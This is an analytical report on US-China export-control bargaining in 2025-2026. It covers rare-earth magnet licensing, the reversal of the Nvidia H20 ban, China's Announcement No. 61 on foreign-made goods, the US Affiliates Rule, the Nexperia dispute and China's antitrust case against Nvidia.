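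By the end of May, talks had stalled, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two presidents would have to step in. Trump and Xi Jinping spoke on 5 June, and their negotiators met in London four days later. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, expected that once the two sides shook hands, the United States would ease export controls and China would release rare earths "in volume". *US Offers to Lift Some Chip Controls* (2025), from the trade newsletter Export Compliance Daily, adds that he excluded Nvidia's most advanced products from the easing and named the H20 as one of them.

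Trump announced on 11 June that China would supply magnets "up front". Transport Topics' *Export Controls Now on the Table in China Trade Talks* reports that US officials were ready to tighten controls on jet-engine parts, or take further action against Huawei, if the rare earths did not arrive. The two governments completed the agreement in late June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Dlouhy, Leinz and Mathieu (2025) that the United States would remove its countermeasures once China had delivered.

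BIS withdrew the software letters at the start of July, less than six weeks after the controls began. Synopsys (2025) announced on 2 July that its restrictions had ended with immediate effect, and Cadence and Siemens followed the next day.

The United States had withdrawn a control, but China kept its licence requirement and promised only to apply it more quickly. Value The Markets' *Deal with Beijing will speed China's export of minerals to the US*, a reprint of an Associated Press story, notes that the requirement still covered all countries and that Beijing could speed up or slow down approvals as it wished.

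### The H20 ban and its reversal

Nvidia had designed the H20 for China, with less computing power than its best chips, to stay within the 2023 US limits. It still had fast memory and worked with Nvidia's software, which most AI developers use. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it now needed a licence to sell the chip to China. According to Nvidia's filing (2025), officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and five days later said the requirement would last "for the indefinite future". Nvidia warned of a charge of up to $5.5 billion and in May booked $4.5 billion for excess stock and purchase commitments.

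On 14 July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences. The indefinite future had lasted three months.

The next day, three officials linked the decision to the trade talks. "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," Lutnick told Reuters, in a report carried by Malay Mail (2025). Bessent called the H20 control "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said that it had been part of the overall trade negotiation. A week later, Lutnick said that the United States had offered to remove the H20 controls if China loosened its restrictions on magnets (Export Compliance Daily, 2025).

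These statements contradict what officials had said in June. On 9 June Hassett excluded the H20 from the bargain. Two days later Bessent told a Senate subcommittee that there was "no quid pro quo in terms of chips for rare earths", and cited the H20 ban as proof that the administration was tightening its controls (Export Compliance Daily, *US Not Easing Chip Export Controls to Get China's Critical Minerals*, 2025). On 12 June Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that he had not approved any controls to gain leverage in the talks.

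The Democratic congressmen Raja Krishnamoorthi and Gregory Meeks put these statements side by side in a letter to Lutnick, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025). They argued that the administration had either let China buy chips that endangered US security or banned a harmless chip to gain leverage over tariffs. Lutnick's defence was that the H20 was now only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and no better than Huawei's best. That could be a third explanation, although the balance between Nvidia and Huawei can hardly have changed so much between April and July.

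### Other reasons to lift the ban

Nvidia had much to gain from a reversal, since China had accounted for $17 billion, or 13%, of its sales in its previous financial year. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump at the White House a few days before the announcement. Krishnamoorthi and Meeks cite a New York Times report that Trump had decided to lift the ban by the end of that hour-long meeting. If so, Trump made the decision after the London agreement, and a company's argument persuaded him.

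That argument was that selling the H20 would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, which would serve US interests whatever China did about magnets. Huang had long said that a ban would push those developers to Huawei, which would use the revenue to improve its chips and then sell them abroad. Administration officials adopted the same reasoning. Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted to the American technology stack". Bessent feared a "digital Belt and Road", meaning a network of countries equipped with Chinese technology.

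If Huawei already made a chip equivalent to the H20, as supporters of selling it argued, the United States gave up little by allowing the sales, and China gained little. Bessent said in August that the H20 was negotiable because it raised no security issue, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). Others thought the chip was valuable to China. Divyansh Kaushik of Beacon Global Strategies, an advisory firm, told Reuters that a million H20s could greatly narrow the American lead in AI or even end it. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, said the chip played a significant part in the rise of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek.

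Money is a weaker explanation, because Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from the licensed chips in August, several weeks after the government had promised the licences. Ray Wang, an analyst quoted by Gordon (2025) in *U.S.-China chip war*, saw the payment as an addition to a decision that came out of the trade truce.

### How much the magnets bought

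The evidence that the United States lifted controls in exchange for magnets is strongest for design software. BIS restricted the software when magnets failed to arrive after the Geneva talks, Lutnick said in advance what would end the restrictions, and they ended soon after China began to deliver. No official gave another reason for lifting them. But the United States had imposed these controls during the dispute, so lifting them only restored the rules in place in early May.

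The sequence of events around the H20 fits more than one explanation. The table shows US imports of Chinese magnets alongside the American decisions. The May and July figures come from Bloomberg Government's *China's Magnet Exports to US Hit Six-Month High After Truce* (2025), and the June figure is calculated from the 76% rise it reports for July.

| Month in 2025 | Magnets from China to the US | American decisions |
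|---|---|---|
| May | 46 tonnes | Restricts design software after Geneva |
| June | about 350 tonnes | Agrees in London to ease some controls |
| July | 619 tonnes | Lifts the software restrictions, then promises H20 licences |

China had increased its shipments sevenfold before Nvidia announced anything. The timing is consistent with Lutnick's account, if the United States waited for the shipments before lifting the H20 ban in return. It is also consistent with a London agreement that covered only the software and jet-engine parts, which China kept to before Trump lifted the ban for other reasons.

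The terms agreed in London would settle the matter, but neither government published them. MOFCOM's statement of 27 June referred to American "restrictive measures" without naming them. When asked about the H20 in July, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson complained in general terms about the politicisation of technology and trade.

The remaining evidence is what officials said, and they had reasons to shade their accounts in both June and July. In June, admitting a trade would have meant telling senators that national security was open to negotiation. In July, when both parties were objecting to the reversal, presenting it as part of a deal for magnets made it look like a success. Still, Lutnick repeated his claim in several interviews and became more specific each time. NTD's *Nvidia's AI Chip Sales to China Tied to Rare Earths Trade Talks* (2025) quotes him as saying that US negotiators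 had told the Chinese, as part of the magnets deal, that sales would resume. Bessent and Sacks supported the substance of his claim. American negotiators more likely than not offered the H20 at some stage, probably after Hassett had publicly ruled it out.

It is much less certain that the ban would have survived without the magnet shortage. Nvidia's lobbying and the argument about dependence both favoured allowing sales, and the administration later allowed sales of the more powerful H200 as well. Rhodium Group attributed the reversal to Trump's liking for deals, Nvidia's persuasion and China's leverage, which seems right. The shortage probably hastened the concession and gave officials a way to justify it, but the evidence doesn't show that it was decisive.

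Before April 2025 Nvidia could sell the H20 to China without a licence, so lifting the ban returned the controls to roughly where the Biden administration had left them. China had not yet obtained a cut in the older limits on advanced chips. But the status of the controls in negotiations had changed. The United States had traditionally kept national-security export controls out of trade talks, and Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, wrote that China had been trying to make them negotiable for more than 40 years. "They have finally succeeded," he concluded, in Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025).

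Padilla also doubted that allies would keep restricting their sales of chipmaking equipment if the United States was willing to trade away its own restrictions. This is a serious problem for using chip controls for safety, because the controls depend on Dutch and Japanese toolmakers as well as on Nvidia. The US government justified the H20 rule by citing the danger of Chinese supercomputers, then withdrew it three months later without showing that the danger had passed. This is a clear case of bargaining dependence, even if lobbying was the main reason for the withdrawal.

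### The licences in late 2026

Exporters of the seven rare earths restricted in April 2025 must still apply for licences, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Under the truce, China suspended a wider set of rare-earth controls from October 2025, and AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that it extended that suspension to 10 January 2027. MOFCOM has also extended its suspension of an April 2025 ban on selling dual-use items to 16 US organisations, but this only allows exporters to apply for licences to sell to them, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

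China's general licences, which let an exporter ship specified goods to approved users for up to three years, were supposed to make licensing less burdensome. After the Busan meeting, the White House said that China would issue them for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, and that this would in practice remove the controls. MOFCOM confirmed in December 2025 that it had granted some. The first went to large magnet makers with established customers.

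A general licence spares those customers the wait before each delivery, but MOFCOM still chooses who qualifies, and a small or new buyer may still have to apply for each shipment. Arms makers are unlikely to be approved. The American description of the licences as an end to the controls was therefore wrong, although trade did recover. *China's magnet exports hit record highs* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the country's worldwide magnet exports reached a record in the first half of 2026, but adds that Beijing was holding back supplies to the United States and Japan.

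In August 2026 US buyers received 512 tonnes of magnets, 13% less than a year earlier and 20% less than in July, but eleven times as much as in May 2025. MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026) reports that the research firm Capital Economics thought China was testing the limits of the truce by slowing approvals. The US government also believed that China had not fully kept its promise of uninterrupted supply. However, the August figures are weak evidence of pressure aimed at the United States, because exports to Germany fell 22%. Purchases in August 2025 were also unusually high because buyers were refilling their stocks after the spring shortage.

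China tightened its restrictions on Japanese firms after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's comments on Taiwan. In July 2026, it exported 111 tonnes of magnets to Japan, 52% less than a year earlier, while its magnet exports to the world as a whole fell only 3.6%, according to News On Japan's *China's Rare-Earth Magnet Exports to Japan Halve in July*. Exports to Japan recovered to 212 tonnes in August, still 17% below the previous year.

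Beijing has also used the licences in its dealings with Europe. In October 2026 MOFCOM's spokesperson offered to keep helping European buyers get approvals and asked European governments to help in return with specific licences that Chinese companies wanted for dual-use goods. Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026) does not identify those goods.

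## The October 2025 rule on goods made abroad

On 9 October 2025 MOFCOM extended its rare-earth controls to goods that foreign companies make outside China. Until then its controls had covered only exports from China, except for a clause in its gallium ban that covered the resale of Chinese goods to US buyers. Under Announcement No. 61, a German firm could need MOFCOM's permission to sell a motor part to a customer in Mexico. This was MOFCOM's first use of Article 49 of the dual-use regulations, which contains China's equivalents of the American de minimis and foreign direct product rules.

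The clauses on foreign-made goods were due to take effect on 1 December. MOFCOM suspended the whole announcement on 7 November, after the meeting in Busan, so those clauses have never applied.

### When a foreign company would need a licence

*Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025, translated by CSET) has an appendix in two parts. Part 1 lists materials: the seven metals that the ministry had controlled in April, some of their alloys, and the oxides of dysprosium and terbium. Part 2 lists products: samarium-cobalt magnets, neodymium magnets containing dysprosium or terbium, "parts, components, and modules" containing any of those magnets, and sputtering targets.

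The rule immediately required companies outside China to get a licence before sending any listed item of Chinese origin on to another foreign country. From December, they would also have needed a licence for a Part 2 product made abroad if Chinese materials from Part 1 made up 0.1% or more of its value.

Suppose a factory in Germany builds a $40 magnet module that contains $0.05 worth of Chinese dysprosium. The dysprosium is 0.125% of the module's value, above the 0.1% at which the rule applies, so the factory needs a licence to export it. In a $60 module, the same amount of dysprosium would be 0.083% of the value, and the factory would not need a licence. Neodymium makes up most of the rare earth in such a magnet, but it does not count towards the threshold because it is not in Part 1. To calculate the share, a manufacturer must know how much dysprosium its magnets contain, where the metal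 came from and what it was worth. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025), warned its clients that they would have to trace materials and allocate value in this way for each product.

The American threshold is usually 25%, which is 250 times China's 0.1%. That ratio exaggerates the difference, because rare earths account for so little of the value of most products that a 25% rule would cover almost nothing made from them. The United States also has some stricter thresholds. Cui Fan, a Beijing professor of trade law who advises MOFCOM, points out in an essay translated in Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert* that the October 2022 chip controls set a threshold of zero for some goods going to China.

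Another clause, also due to take effect in December, had no minimum. It covered listed items made abroad with Chinese technology for mining, separating or smelting rare earths, making magnets or recycling. In CSET's translation the item must also use Chinese rare earths, but this is probably a mistranslation. Mayer Brown and another law firm, Pillsbury, read the clause as requiring only Chinese technology, and the relevant part of Article 49 mentions only technology. The difference matters to anyone trying to replace Chinese supply. On the law firms' reading, a refinery in Malaysia that separated Australian ore with Chinese know-how would need MOFCOM's permission to export the dysprosium oxide, even though none of the metal came from China.

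### Who would be refused

MOFCOM said it would "in principle" refuse applications for foreign military users, the same wording it had used in the gallium ban. It would also refuse applications for companies on its control list or watch list, and for any subsidiary or branch in which a listed company holds at least 50%. It would likewise refuse applications for goods that could be used for weapons of mass destruction or terrorism, or to improve "potential military capabilities".

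Exporters would have struggled to apply these tests. Mengyun Qiu, a Chinese export-control lawyer, writes in CTILS's *Chambers Global Practice Guides* (2026) that MOFCOM had not defined "foreign military users". This would have been a problem for suppliers to companies that make both airliners and fighter jets. Cui notes that MOFCOM had not published any names from its watch list either, so an exporter could not check whether a customer belonged to a company on it.

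MOFCOM promised to decide licence applications related to chips and AI case by case. This applied to items for developing or producing logic chips at 14 nanometres or below or memory chips with 256 or more layers, items for making the equipment and materials those chips require, and items for developing AI with potential military uses. Qiu describes such applications as generally not approved, which is stricter than the announcement's wording. MOFCOM could approve a shipment to one chipmaker and refuse a shipment to another. Exporters needed no licence for humanitarian shipments, but had to email MOFCOM within ten working days after the export.

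MOFCOM issued five other control announcements on the same day, which applied to exports from China or to Chinese know-how. Pillsbury summarises their contents.

| Announcement (2025) | What it controlled | Due to start |
|---|---|---|
| No. 55 | Synthetic diamond powder and crystals, diamond wire saws and grinding wheels, and some equipment for growing diamond | 8 November |
| No. 56 | Furnaces, presses and other rare-earth equipment, with ores and the chemicals used in separation | 8 November |
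| No. 57 | Holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium, and products containing them | 8 November |
| No. 58 | High-performance lithium batteries, graphite anode materials, and the equipment and know-how for making them | 8 November |
| No. 62 | Technology for mining, separating and smelting rare earths, making magnets and recycling | 9 October |

With No. 57, MOFCOM would have required export licences for twelve of the seventeen rare earths. No. 62 may have mattered more in the long run. Under it, a Chinese engineer would need a licence to teach a foreign company how to separate rare earths, or to work for one, even if no document crossed a border. Chinese exporters would also need a licence for uncontrolled goods if they knew the goods would substantially help a rare-earth plant abroad. Pillsbury says No. 62 took effect on 8 November, but Cui and Mayer Brown report that it took effect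 immediately.

### Whether the rule covered the chip industry

Many Western commentators read No. 61 as a claim of power over the whole chip industry. Farrell wrote that China was asserting power over "the entire semiconductor supply chain". Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the US National Security Council under President Biden, said in *EMERGENCY POD* (Schneider and Ottinger, 2025) that the rule covered any use of Chinese rare earths to make a logic chip at 14 nanometres or below. He spoke the day after MOFCOM published the rule, and said people were still digesting the text.

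The October 2025 rule does not list chips among the items it controls. Its paragraph about 14-nanometre chips sets out how MOFCOM will judge licence applications, and applies only to items that already need a licence. A Taiwanese factory could therefore sell a finished processor to an American customer without a licence from MOFCOM, however small the processor's transistors were.

MOFCOM would have gained power over some of what that factory buys. A sputtering target consists largely of the metal it deposits, so one made with Chinese terbium or scandium would easily exceed the 0.1% threshold. A Japanese company selling such a target to Taiwan would need a licence, and MOFCOM would decide case by case. The same would apply to a replacement motor or magnet assembly for a chipmaking machine if it contained enough Chinese dysprosium. The list includes yttrium metal but not yttrium oxide, which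 protects etching chambers. Exports of the oxide from China already needed a licence under the April rule, but No. 61 placed no condition on foreign companies that passed it on.

The case for a wider reading rests on a form at the end of the announcement. It contains MOFCOM's wording for the declaration of compliance that each seller of controlled goods had to give the next buyer. According to the form, if the goods become part of another item that "can be used independently", and Chinese rare earths make up more than 0.1% of that item's value, exporting that item also needs a licence. The form does not limit this to the products in Part 2, so read literally, it could apply to a car, a robot or a computer.

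Even on this reading, an AI processor would almost certainly fall below the threshold. A $10,000 processor would have to contain $10 worth of controlled Chinese rare earths to reach it. A metal film 100 nanometres thick covering an entire 30-centimetre wafer weighs less than a tenth of a gram, and the wafer yields dozens of large processors. Expensive machines would also fall below the threshold, since a $200 million lithography machine would need to contain $200,000 worth of the listed materials. Cheaper goods with strong magnets are more likely to reach it. A $200 hard disk drive would need only 20 cents' worth of dysprosium, and a $30,000 car would need $30 worth, which is conceivable for an electric car.

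A template is a weak basis for extending a rule beyond the items it lists, and MOFCOM had applied narrower controls to exports from China itself. Pillsbury notes that the ministry had exempted electronic components and products made from magnets from the April licences. Under the broad reading, a disk drive assembled in Thailand would need a licence, but the same drive assembled in China would not. MOFCOM may have intended this difference, since it would reward companies for assembling products in China, but more likely it drafted the form loosely, and it never had to settle the question. The announcement gave MOFCOM considerable power over magnet makers, some power over suppliers to chip factories, and practically none over AI chips themselves.

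### Whether MOFCOM could have enforced it

Qiu warns that China could confiscate the proceeds of a breach and impose a fine of five to ten times the value of the transaction. But MOFCOM can only collect a fine from a company with something to lose in China. McGuire gave the example of TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced processors. If TSMC used Chinese rare earths without a licence, China could try to send inspectors to Taiwan, but Taiwan would not welcome them. China could also threaten to keep TSMC's chips out of the country, but McGuire called this "a very empty threat" because China needs those chips.

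Chris Miller, the chip historian who wrote *Chip War*, told Schneider and Ottinger that chipmakers use very small volumes of these materials and that many companies had built up stocks. They might also find other suppliers, or buy in ways that China could not detect. He expected a shortage of magnets to slow the building of new chipmaking tools rather than stop existing factories, but stressed how uncertain this was, since nobody had ever tried to run the industry without Chinese supplies.

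Magnet makers are in a weaker position because they need a constant supply of dysprosium or terbium. Instead of fining a Japanese or German magnet maker that broke the rule, MOFCOM could refuse the next export licence to the company's Chinese supplier, which has to name the final user when it applies. With the declarations of compliance, each buyer along the chain would know that its goods contained controlled material and could not plausibly claim ignorance. MOFCOM could also have asked to see the declarations to learn how rare earths move between foreign firms, the kind of information that companies were already reluctant to supply.

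Companies often obey such a rule without waiting to see if anyone checks. In February 2026, three months into the suspension, Qiu was still advising firms to manage their supply chains as No. 61 required. A large carmaker with factories in China would probably take that advice. MOFCOM could therefore have enforced the rule fairly well against firms that depend on China for supplies or sales, but poorly against small traders and chip factories. The gallium ban had already shown how hard it is to track a few tonnes of metal once they leave the country.

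### The Affiliates Rule

BIS had brought its own 50% rule, the Affiliates Rule, into force on 29 September, ten days before MOFCOM's announcement. Until then, a company on the Entity List could generally keep buying American goods through an unlisted subsidiary. The rule extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by listed parties.

The law firm Paul Weiss explains that the rule added together the stakes held by listed companies. If one listed company owned 30% of a factory and another owned 25%, together they held 55%, and exporters needed a licence to supply the factory. If the owners faced different restrictions, the strictest applied. Exporters now had to find out who owned a customer as well as check its name against a list. The rule also covered companies on a list of military end users and some under US sanctions.

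McGuire called the rule "normal regulatory maintenance". The US Treasury already treated majority-owned companies this way in its financial sanctions, and he thought the Entity List was broken if a company could avoid it by using a subsidiary. But Cui estimates that the rule raised the number of Chinese firms under restriction from about 1,100 to many thousands. He adds that some American companies stopped trading with Chinese partners because they could not tell whether the rule covered them.

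It probably changed little for the most powerful AI chips, which already needed a licence for any buyer in China. It mattered more for goods that are controlled only when the buyer is on a list, such as the less advanced tools and parts that a chip factory also needs. It closed one way around the existing controls without adding new goods to them.

### Each side's account of who escalated

Cui presents the Affiliates Rule as one of a series of provocations. On 12 September BIS added 23 Chinese companies to the Entity List, 13 of them in the chip industry. Chinese and American negotiators met in Madrid on 14 and 15 September, and on 16 September BIS added 11 more companies. The Affiliates Rule followed, and on 8 October BIS listed another 16. By Cui's count, the United States introduced about 20 restrictive measures after Madrid. MOFCOM gave the same account in a statement on 11 October, quoted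 by Mayer Brown, and complained that all this had happened "in just 20 days". China also acted in these weeks. It opened two trade investigations into US chips and chip policy on 13 September and listed six American companies later in the month.

US officials said No. 61 came "out of the blue". Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, called it a "global supply-chain power grab" and denied that it was proportional retaliation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pointed out that it applied to every country, and urged US allies to respond together. Another official told the Financial Times that China could not have written such complicated rules in two weeks and had used the Affiliates Rule as an excuse.

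Cui accepts that the preparation took longer. The Communist Party called in October 2019 for laws that would apply outside China, and the legislature and government followed with a series of them, ending with Article 49 in December 2024. This only partly answers the official's complaint, because a government can prepare a measure for years and still use it in response to a recent event. The 50% clause resembles the American one so closely, and followed it so soon, that MOFCOM very likely added it in reply. The rest of the package was probably ready earlier.

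The two governments also disagree about whether China gave notice. China says it told Washington in advance through a channel the two countries keep for export controls, while Greer expressed surprise. Cui suspects that both accounts are true and that American departments did not pass the message on.

It is harder to judge whether China's response was proportionate. Cui argues that China remained more restrained than the United States, because it controlled about 900 items and listed 82 organisations, while the United States controlled more than 3,000 items and listed more than 1,100 organisations from mainland China alone. Rush Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, saw a clear escalation. He argued that an equivalent American measure would require a licence for every sale, anywhere in the world, of any chip made with US technology, which the United States has never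 demanded. Doshi's comparison fits the wide reading of No. 61 better than the narrow one. But he is right that the Affiliates Rule restricted sales to particular companies, whereas MOFCOM claimed a say in trade between third countries outside the dispute. China's response went further than the measure that prompted it, but not further than the American system as a whole, which had applied to foreign-made goods for decades.

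The starting date suggests that MOFCOM wanted something to negotiate with. Trump and Xi were due to meet at the end of October, and the clauses on foreign goods would take effect a month later. Miller and McGuire both took this as a move ahead of the talks. Trump responded by threatening to add a 100% tariff to Chinese goods from 1 November, to control exports of "critical software" and to cancel the meeting.

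McGuire would have preferred a matching licence requirement. He proposed that from 1 December the United States should require licences for all chips of 14 nanometres or below going to China, including those inside phones and cars, and withdraw the requirement if China withdrew No. 61. He wanted a new measure because, if the United States retaliated with a control it needed anyway for national security, it would have to give up that control in the settlement and could not easily bring it back. Miller doubted that Beijing would believe such a broad threat, because carrying it out would disrupt the supply of smartphones. He also thought that Chinese leaders could tolerate more economic pain than American ones, and recalled how quickly the White House had reacted to the shortage of car magnets that spring.

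### Nexperia

The Affiliates Rule also became part of a dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes diodes, transistors and other simple chips that carmakers use in very large numbers. Its owner is the Chinese company Wingtech, which BIS had put on the Entity List in December 2024, so the rule covered Nexperia too. On 30 September, a day after the rule came into force, the Dutch government gave itself the power to block Nexperia's management decisions. An Amsterdam court then suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng.

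Cui writes that the Dutch acted under American pressure and cited the 50% rule, which makes Nexperia the first concrete case of harm to a Chinese investor. The Dutch government denied this and said it acted because of serious failings in the company's management and the risk that production and know-how would leave Europe. The timing supports Cui's view that the American rule played some part. But the rule only restricts what exporters may sell to a company. It does not give any government control over that company's management, and the Dutch used their own law.

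MOFCOM responded in early October by barring exports from Nexperia's plants in China, which packaged most of its chips. Carmakers in several countries soon ran short of parts that cost a few cents each. China let shipments resume after the Busan meeting, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November 2025. The court's measures remained, and the European and Chinese halves of the company have been in conflict since.

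In September 2026 Wingtech announced that a court in Dongguan had frozen about 2.14 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and an affiliate, according to Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026). Nexperia sued in Amsterdam against Wingtech, Zhang and two of its own Chinese units, claiming losses of $2 billion and accusing them of building a competing supply chain in China. Wingtech dismissed that accusation in Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026). Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026) reports that a Dutch court also granted Nexperia an injunction protecting its intellectual property in the EU.

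The Amsterdam court imposed further limits on Wingtech's dealings with Nexperia in mid-November, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*. By then Wingtech's shares had fallen more than 70% since the start of the year. The court-appointed officials running Nexperia are now looking for investors to buy a majority or minority stake. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that Wingtech accuses them of proposing to split off the Chinese operations, and that they deny planning to divide the company. The truce restarted deliveries within weeks, but a year later it has not reunited the company.

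### One suspension for another

Trump and Xi met in Busan on 30 October 2025. Two days later the White House published its account of their deal, under which the United States would suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year from 10 November. The deal also included Chinese promises about investigations of US chip companies. On 7 November MOFCOM issued *商务部、海关总署公告2025年第70号* (2025), a single sentence suspending Nos. 55 to 58, 61 and 62 until 10 November 2026. MOFCOM gave no reason and did not mention the United States. China suspended its ban on selling gallium to US buyers separately, and that suspension now lasts until 27 January 2027, according to *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (Wang, 2026).

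China gave up less than the United States in the two suspensions, because most of the measures it suspended had not yet taken effect. Only No. 62 and the clause on reselling Chinese materials were in force. The American Affiliates Rule had been in force for six weeks and had already changed how American companies dealt with Chinese customers. The United States did avoid a serious threat, since the carmakers' shortage in the spring had shown what a stricter system could do. But China kept the April licensing requirements for seven rare earths, which had caused that shortage.

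BIS also had to suspend more than the dispute with China required. Paul Weiss understood that the suspension would apply to the entire rule, not only to companies with Chinese owners. Subsidiaries of listed firms from other countries, such as Russia, would therefore benefit too, even though their governments had offered nothing in return.

McGuire had warned of this outcome three weeks earlier, although the United States had not adopted the Affiliates Rule as retaliation. He regarded the rule as a fix for a tool that did not work, and the United States suspended it after China objected. The suspension is a stronger example of bargaining dependence than the H20 ban, because Nvidia's lobbying could also explain the H20 decision, while the White House itself described the suspension as part of a deal with China. Supporters of the suspension could reply that the rule is only on hold. BIS stated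 in November 2025 that the licence requirements would return automatically after a year unless it extended the suspension, and that it would keep assessing the security risk from affiliates in the meantime.

### Two more months

BIS did extend it. Bessent announced on 23 September 2026, after meeting the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, that the truce would continue until 10 January 2027. *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that he wanted to find out whether the two countries could reach "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things". He was satisfied with China's purchases of soybeans but not with those of other farm goods. Bessent, the official responsible for the truce, was also discussing a regular dialogue on AI with the Chinese leadership, including a channel for reporting serious AI incidents.

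The legal changes came on 9 November, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) in the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette. It keeps the Affiliates Rule on hold until 10 January. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, signed it. He had told Congress in June 2025 that he had approved no controls for the sake of leverage. In the notice, BIS did not mention China or claim that the risk from subsidiaries had fallen. It had not yet considered the public comments on the original rule and left them for later rulemaking.

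MOFCOM acted on the same day. Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026), a short news summary, lists the same six announcements and gives the new period as 11 November to 10 January, so the suspension continues without a gap. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) reports that China also extended its suspension of extra tariffs, special port fees and measures against 27 American organisations, while the United States extended the suspension of its measures against Chinese shipping. Officials from both countries had spoken by video three days earlier.

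Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and praised relations between their countries. They did not resolve the disputes over AI chips and export controls (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) questioned how much strain the truce could take, given the unfinished tariff deal and new American restrictions on AI chips.

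If neither government acts by 10 January, both 50% rules will return. Companies have already had to follow the American rule for six weeks, but none has had to apply China's 0.1% threshold. The threshold's original starting date has long passed, so foreign manufacturers would presumably have to comply with it immediately.

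## Competition and security cases against US chip companies

China is one of the largest markets for US chip companies, so its regulators can pressure them without withholding minerals. A legal case affects one company, which may then lobby its own government for relief, whereas a restriction on gallium or magnets affects every firm that needs the material.

Merger review gives Chinese regulators their most lasting leverage over US chip companies. Wei Shilin, a Beijing specialist in competition law, told 倪 (2024), in *涉嫌违反中国反垄断法,英伟达被立案调查*, that foreign companies must notify SAMR, China's competition authority, of a merger if their sales in China and worldwide exceed certain thresholds. This applies even if neither company is Chinese. If they merge without approval, SAMR can fine them and order them to undo the merger. Delay alone can end a deal. Qualcomm, a US maker of phone chips, gave up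 its purchase of the Dutch chipmaker NXP in 2018 after a Chinese review that lasted about 18 months, according to the law firm Akin Gump's commentary on a later case, *Nvidia/Mellanox* (2020).

SAMR can also approve a merger on conditions that bind the company for years, and can later investigate whether the company has met them. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, can review the security of products that operators of important networks buy. MOFCOM can open an anti-dumping case if it suspects foreign companies are selling goods in China below their normal price, and can then put an extra duty on the imports.

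### The Mellanox conditions

In March 2019 Nvidia agreed to buy Mellanox, an Israeli company whose equipment links the processors in a data centre, for $6.9 billion. The United States and Mexico approved the purchase, and the European Commission decided not to oppose it (Publications Office of the EU, *Beslut om att inte göra invändningar mot en anmäld koncentration*, 2020). China's review took longest. Caixin (2020) reported that SAMR, the Chinese market regulator, made Nvidia resubmit documents several times and approved the deal on 16 April 2020, almost a year after Nvidia first applied.

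SAMR worried that Nvidia could use its strength in one product to sell the other. A data centre that needed Nvidia's processors, for example, might have had to buy Mellanox's equipment too. SAMR put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for graphics processors used in computing at 95% to 100%. Mellanox had 80% to 85% of the Chinese market for specialised network equipment and 65% to 70% of the market for fast Ethernet adapters. Akin Gump's lawyers note that SAMR relies on this kind of argument more readily than other large competition authorities.

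The approval came with seven conditions, and SAMR kept two of them confidential. Akin Gump and Wallstreetcn's *The State Administration for Market Regulation has launched further antitrust investigations* (2025) describe the public ones, which require Nvidia to:

- sell processors and network equipment separately, and treat customers who buy only one as well as those who buy both;
- keep supplying the Chinese market on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and let customers build up stocks for up to a year;
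- keep its products compatible with other manufacturers' equipment;
- keep certain Mellanox communication software open source;
- protect rival manufacturers' confidential information, partly by keeping its processor and networking teams apart.

SAMR had never before required a company to let its customers stockpile. Akin Gump's lawyers believed that this condition, and to some extent the one on open-source software, addressed fears that the United States would tighten its export rules. If so, SAMR was preparing for American chip controls two and a half years before BIS introduced them. SAMR had also never published a decision with confidential conditions. The lawyers guessed that it withheld those conditions for national security reasons, because some of Mellanox's supercomputing customers probably had military connections.

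The conditions stay in force until SAMR agrees to remove them. Nvidia may ask it to do so after six years, and SAMR decides after looking at competition in the market. SAMR can check compliance itself or through a trustee.

### From the investigation to the finding

On 9 December 2024, a week after the BIS chip package and six days after MOFCOM's gallium ban, SAMR announced that it was investigating Nvidia for suspected breaches of the competition law and the Mellanox conditions. Relations had looked better in November, when a vice commerce minister received a senior Nvidia executive in Beijing and told him that China supported the company's efforts to "take root" there, according to Global Times' *China’s top market regulator launches probe into Nvidia* (2024).

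SAMR officials then spent months interviewing people and collecting legal opinions, according to a Financial Times report in Briefly's *China rules that Nvidia violated its antitrust laws*. During the same period, Chinese officials summoned Nvidia over the security of its H20 chip, a summons that Caixin's *China Escalates Antitrust Scrutiny of Nvidia Over Mellanox Deal* (2025) lists in its chronology of the case.

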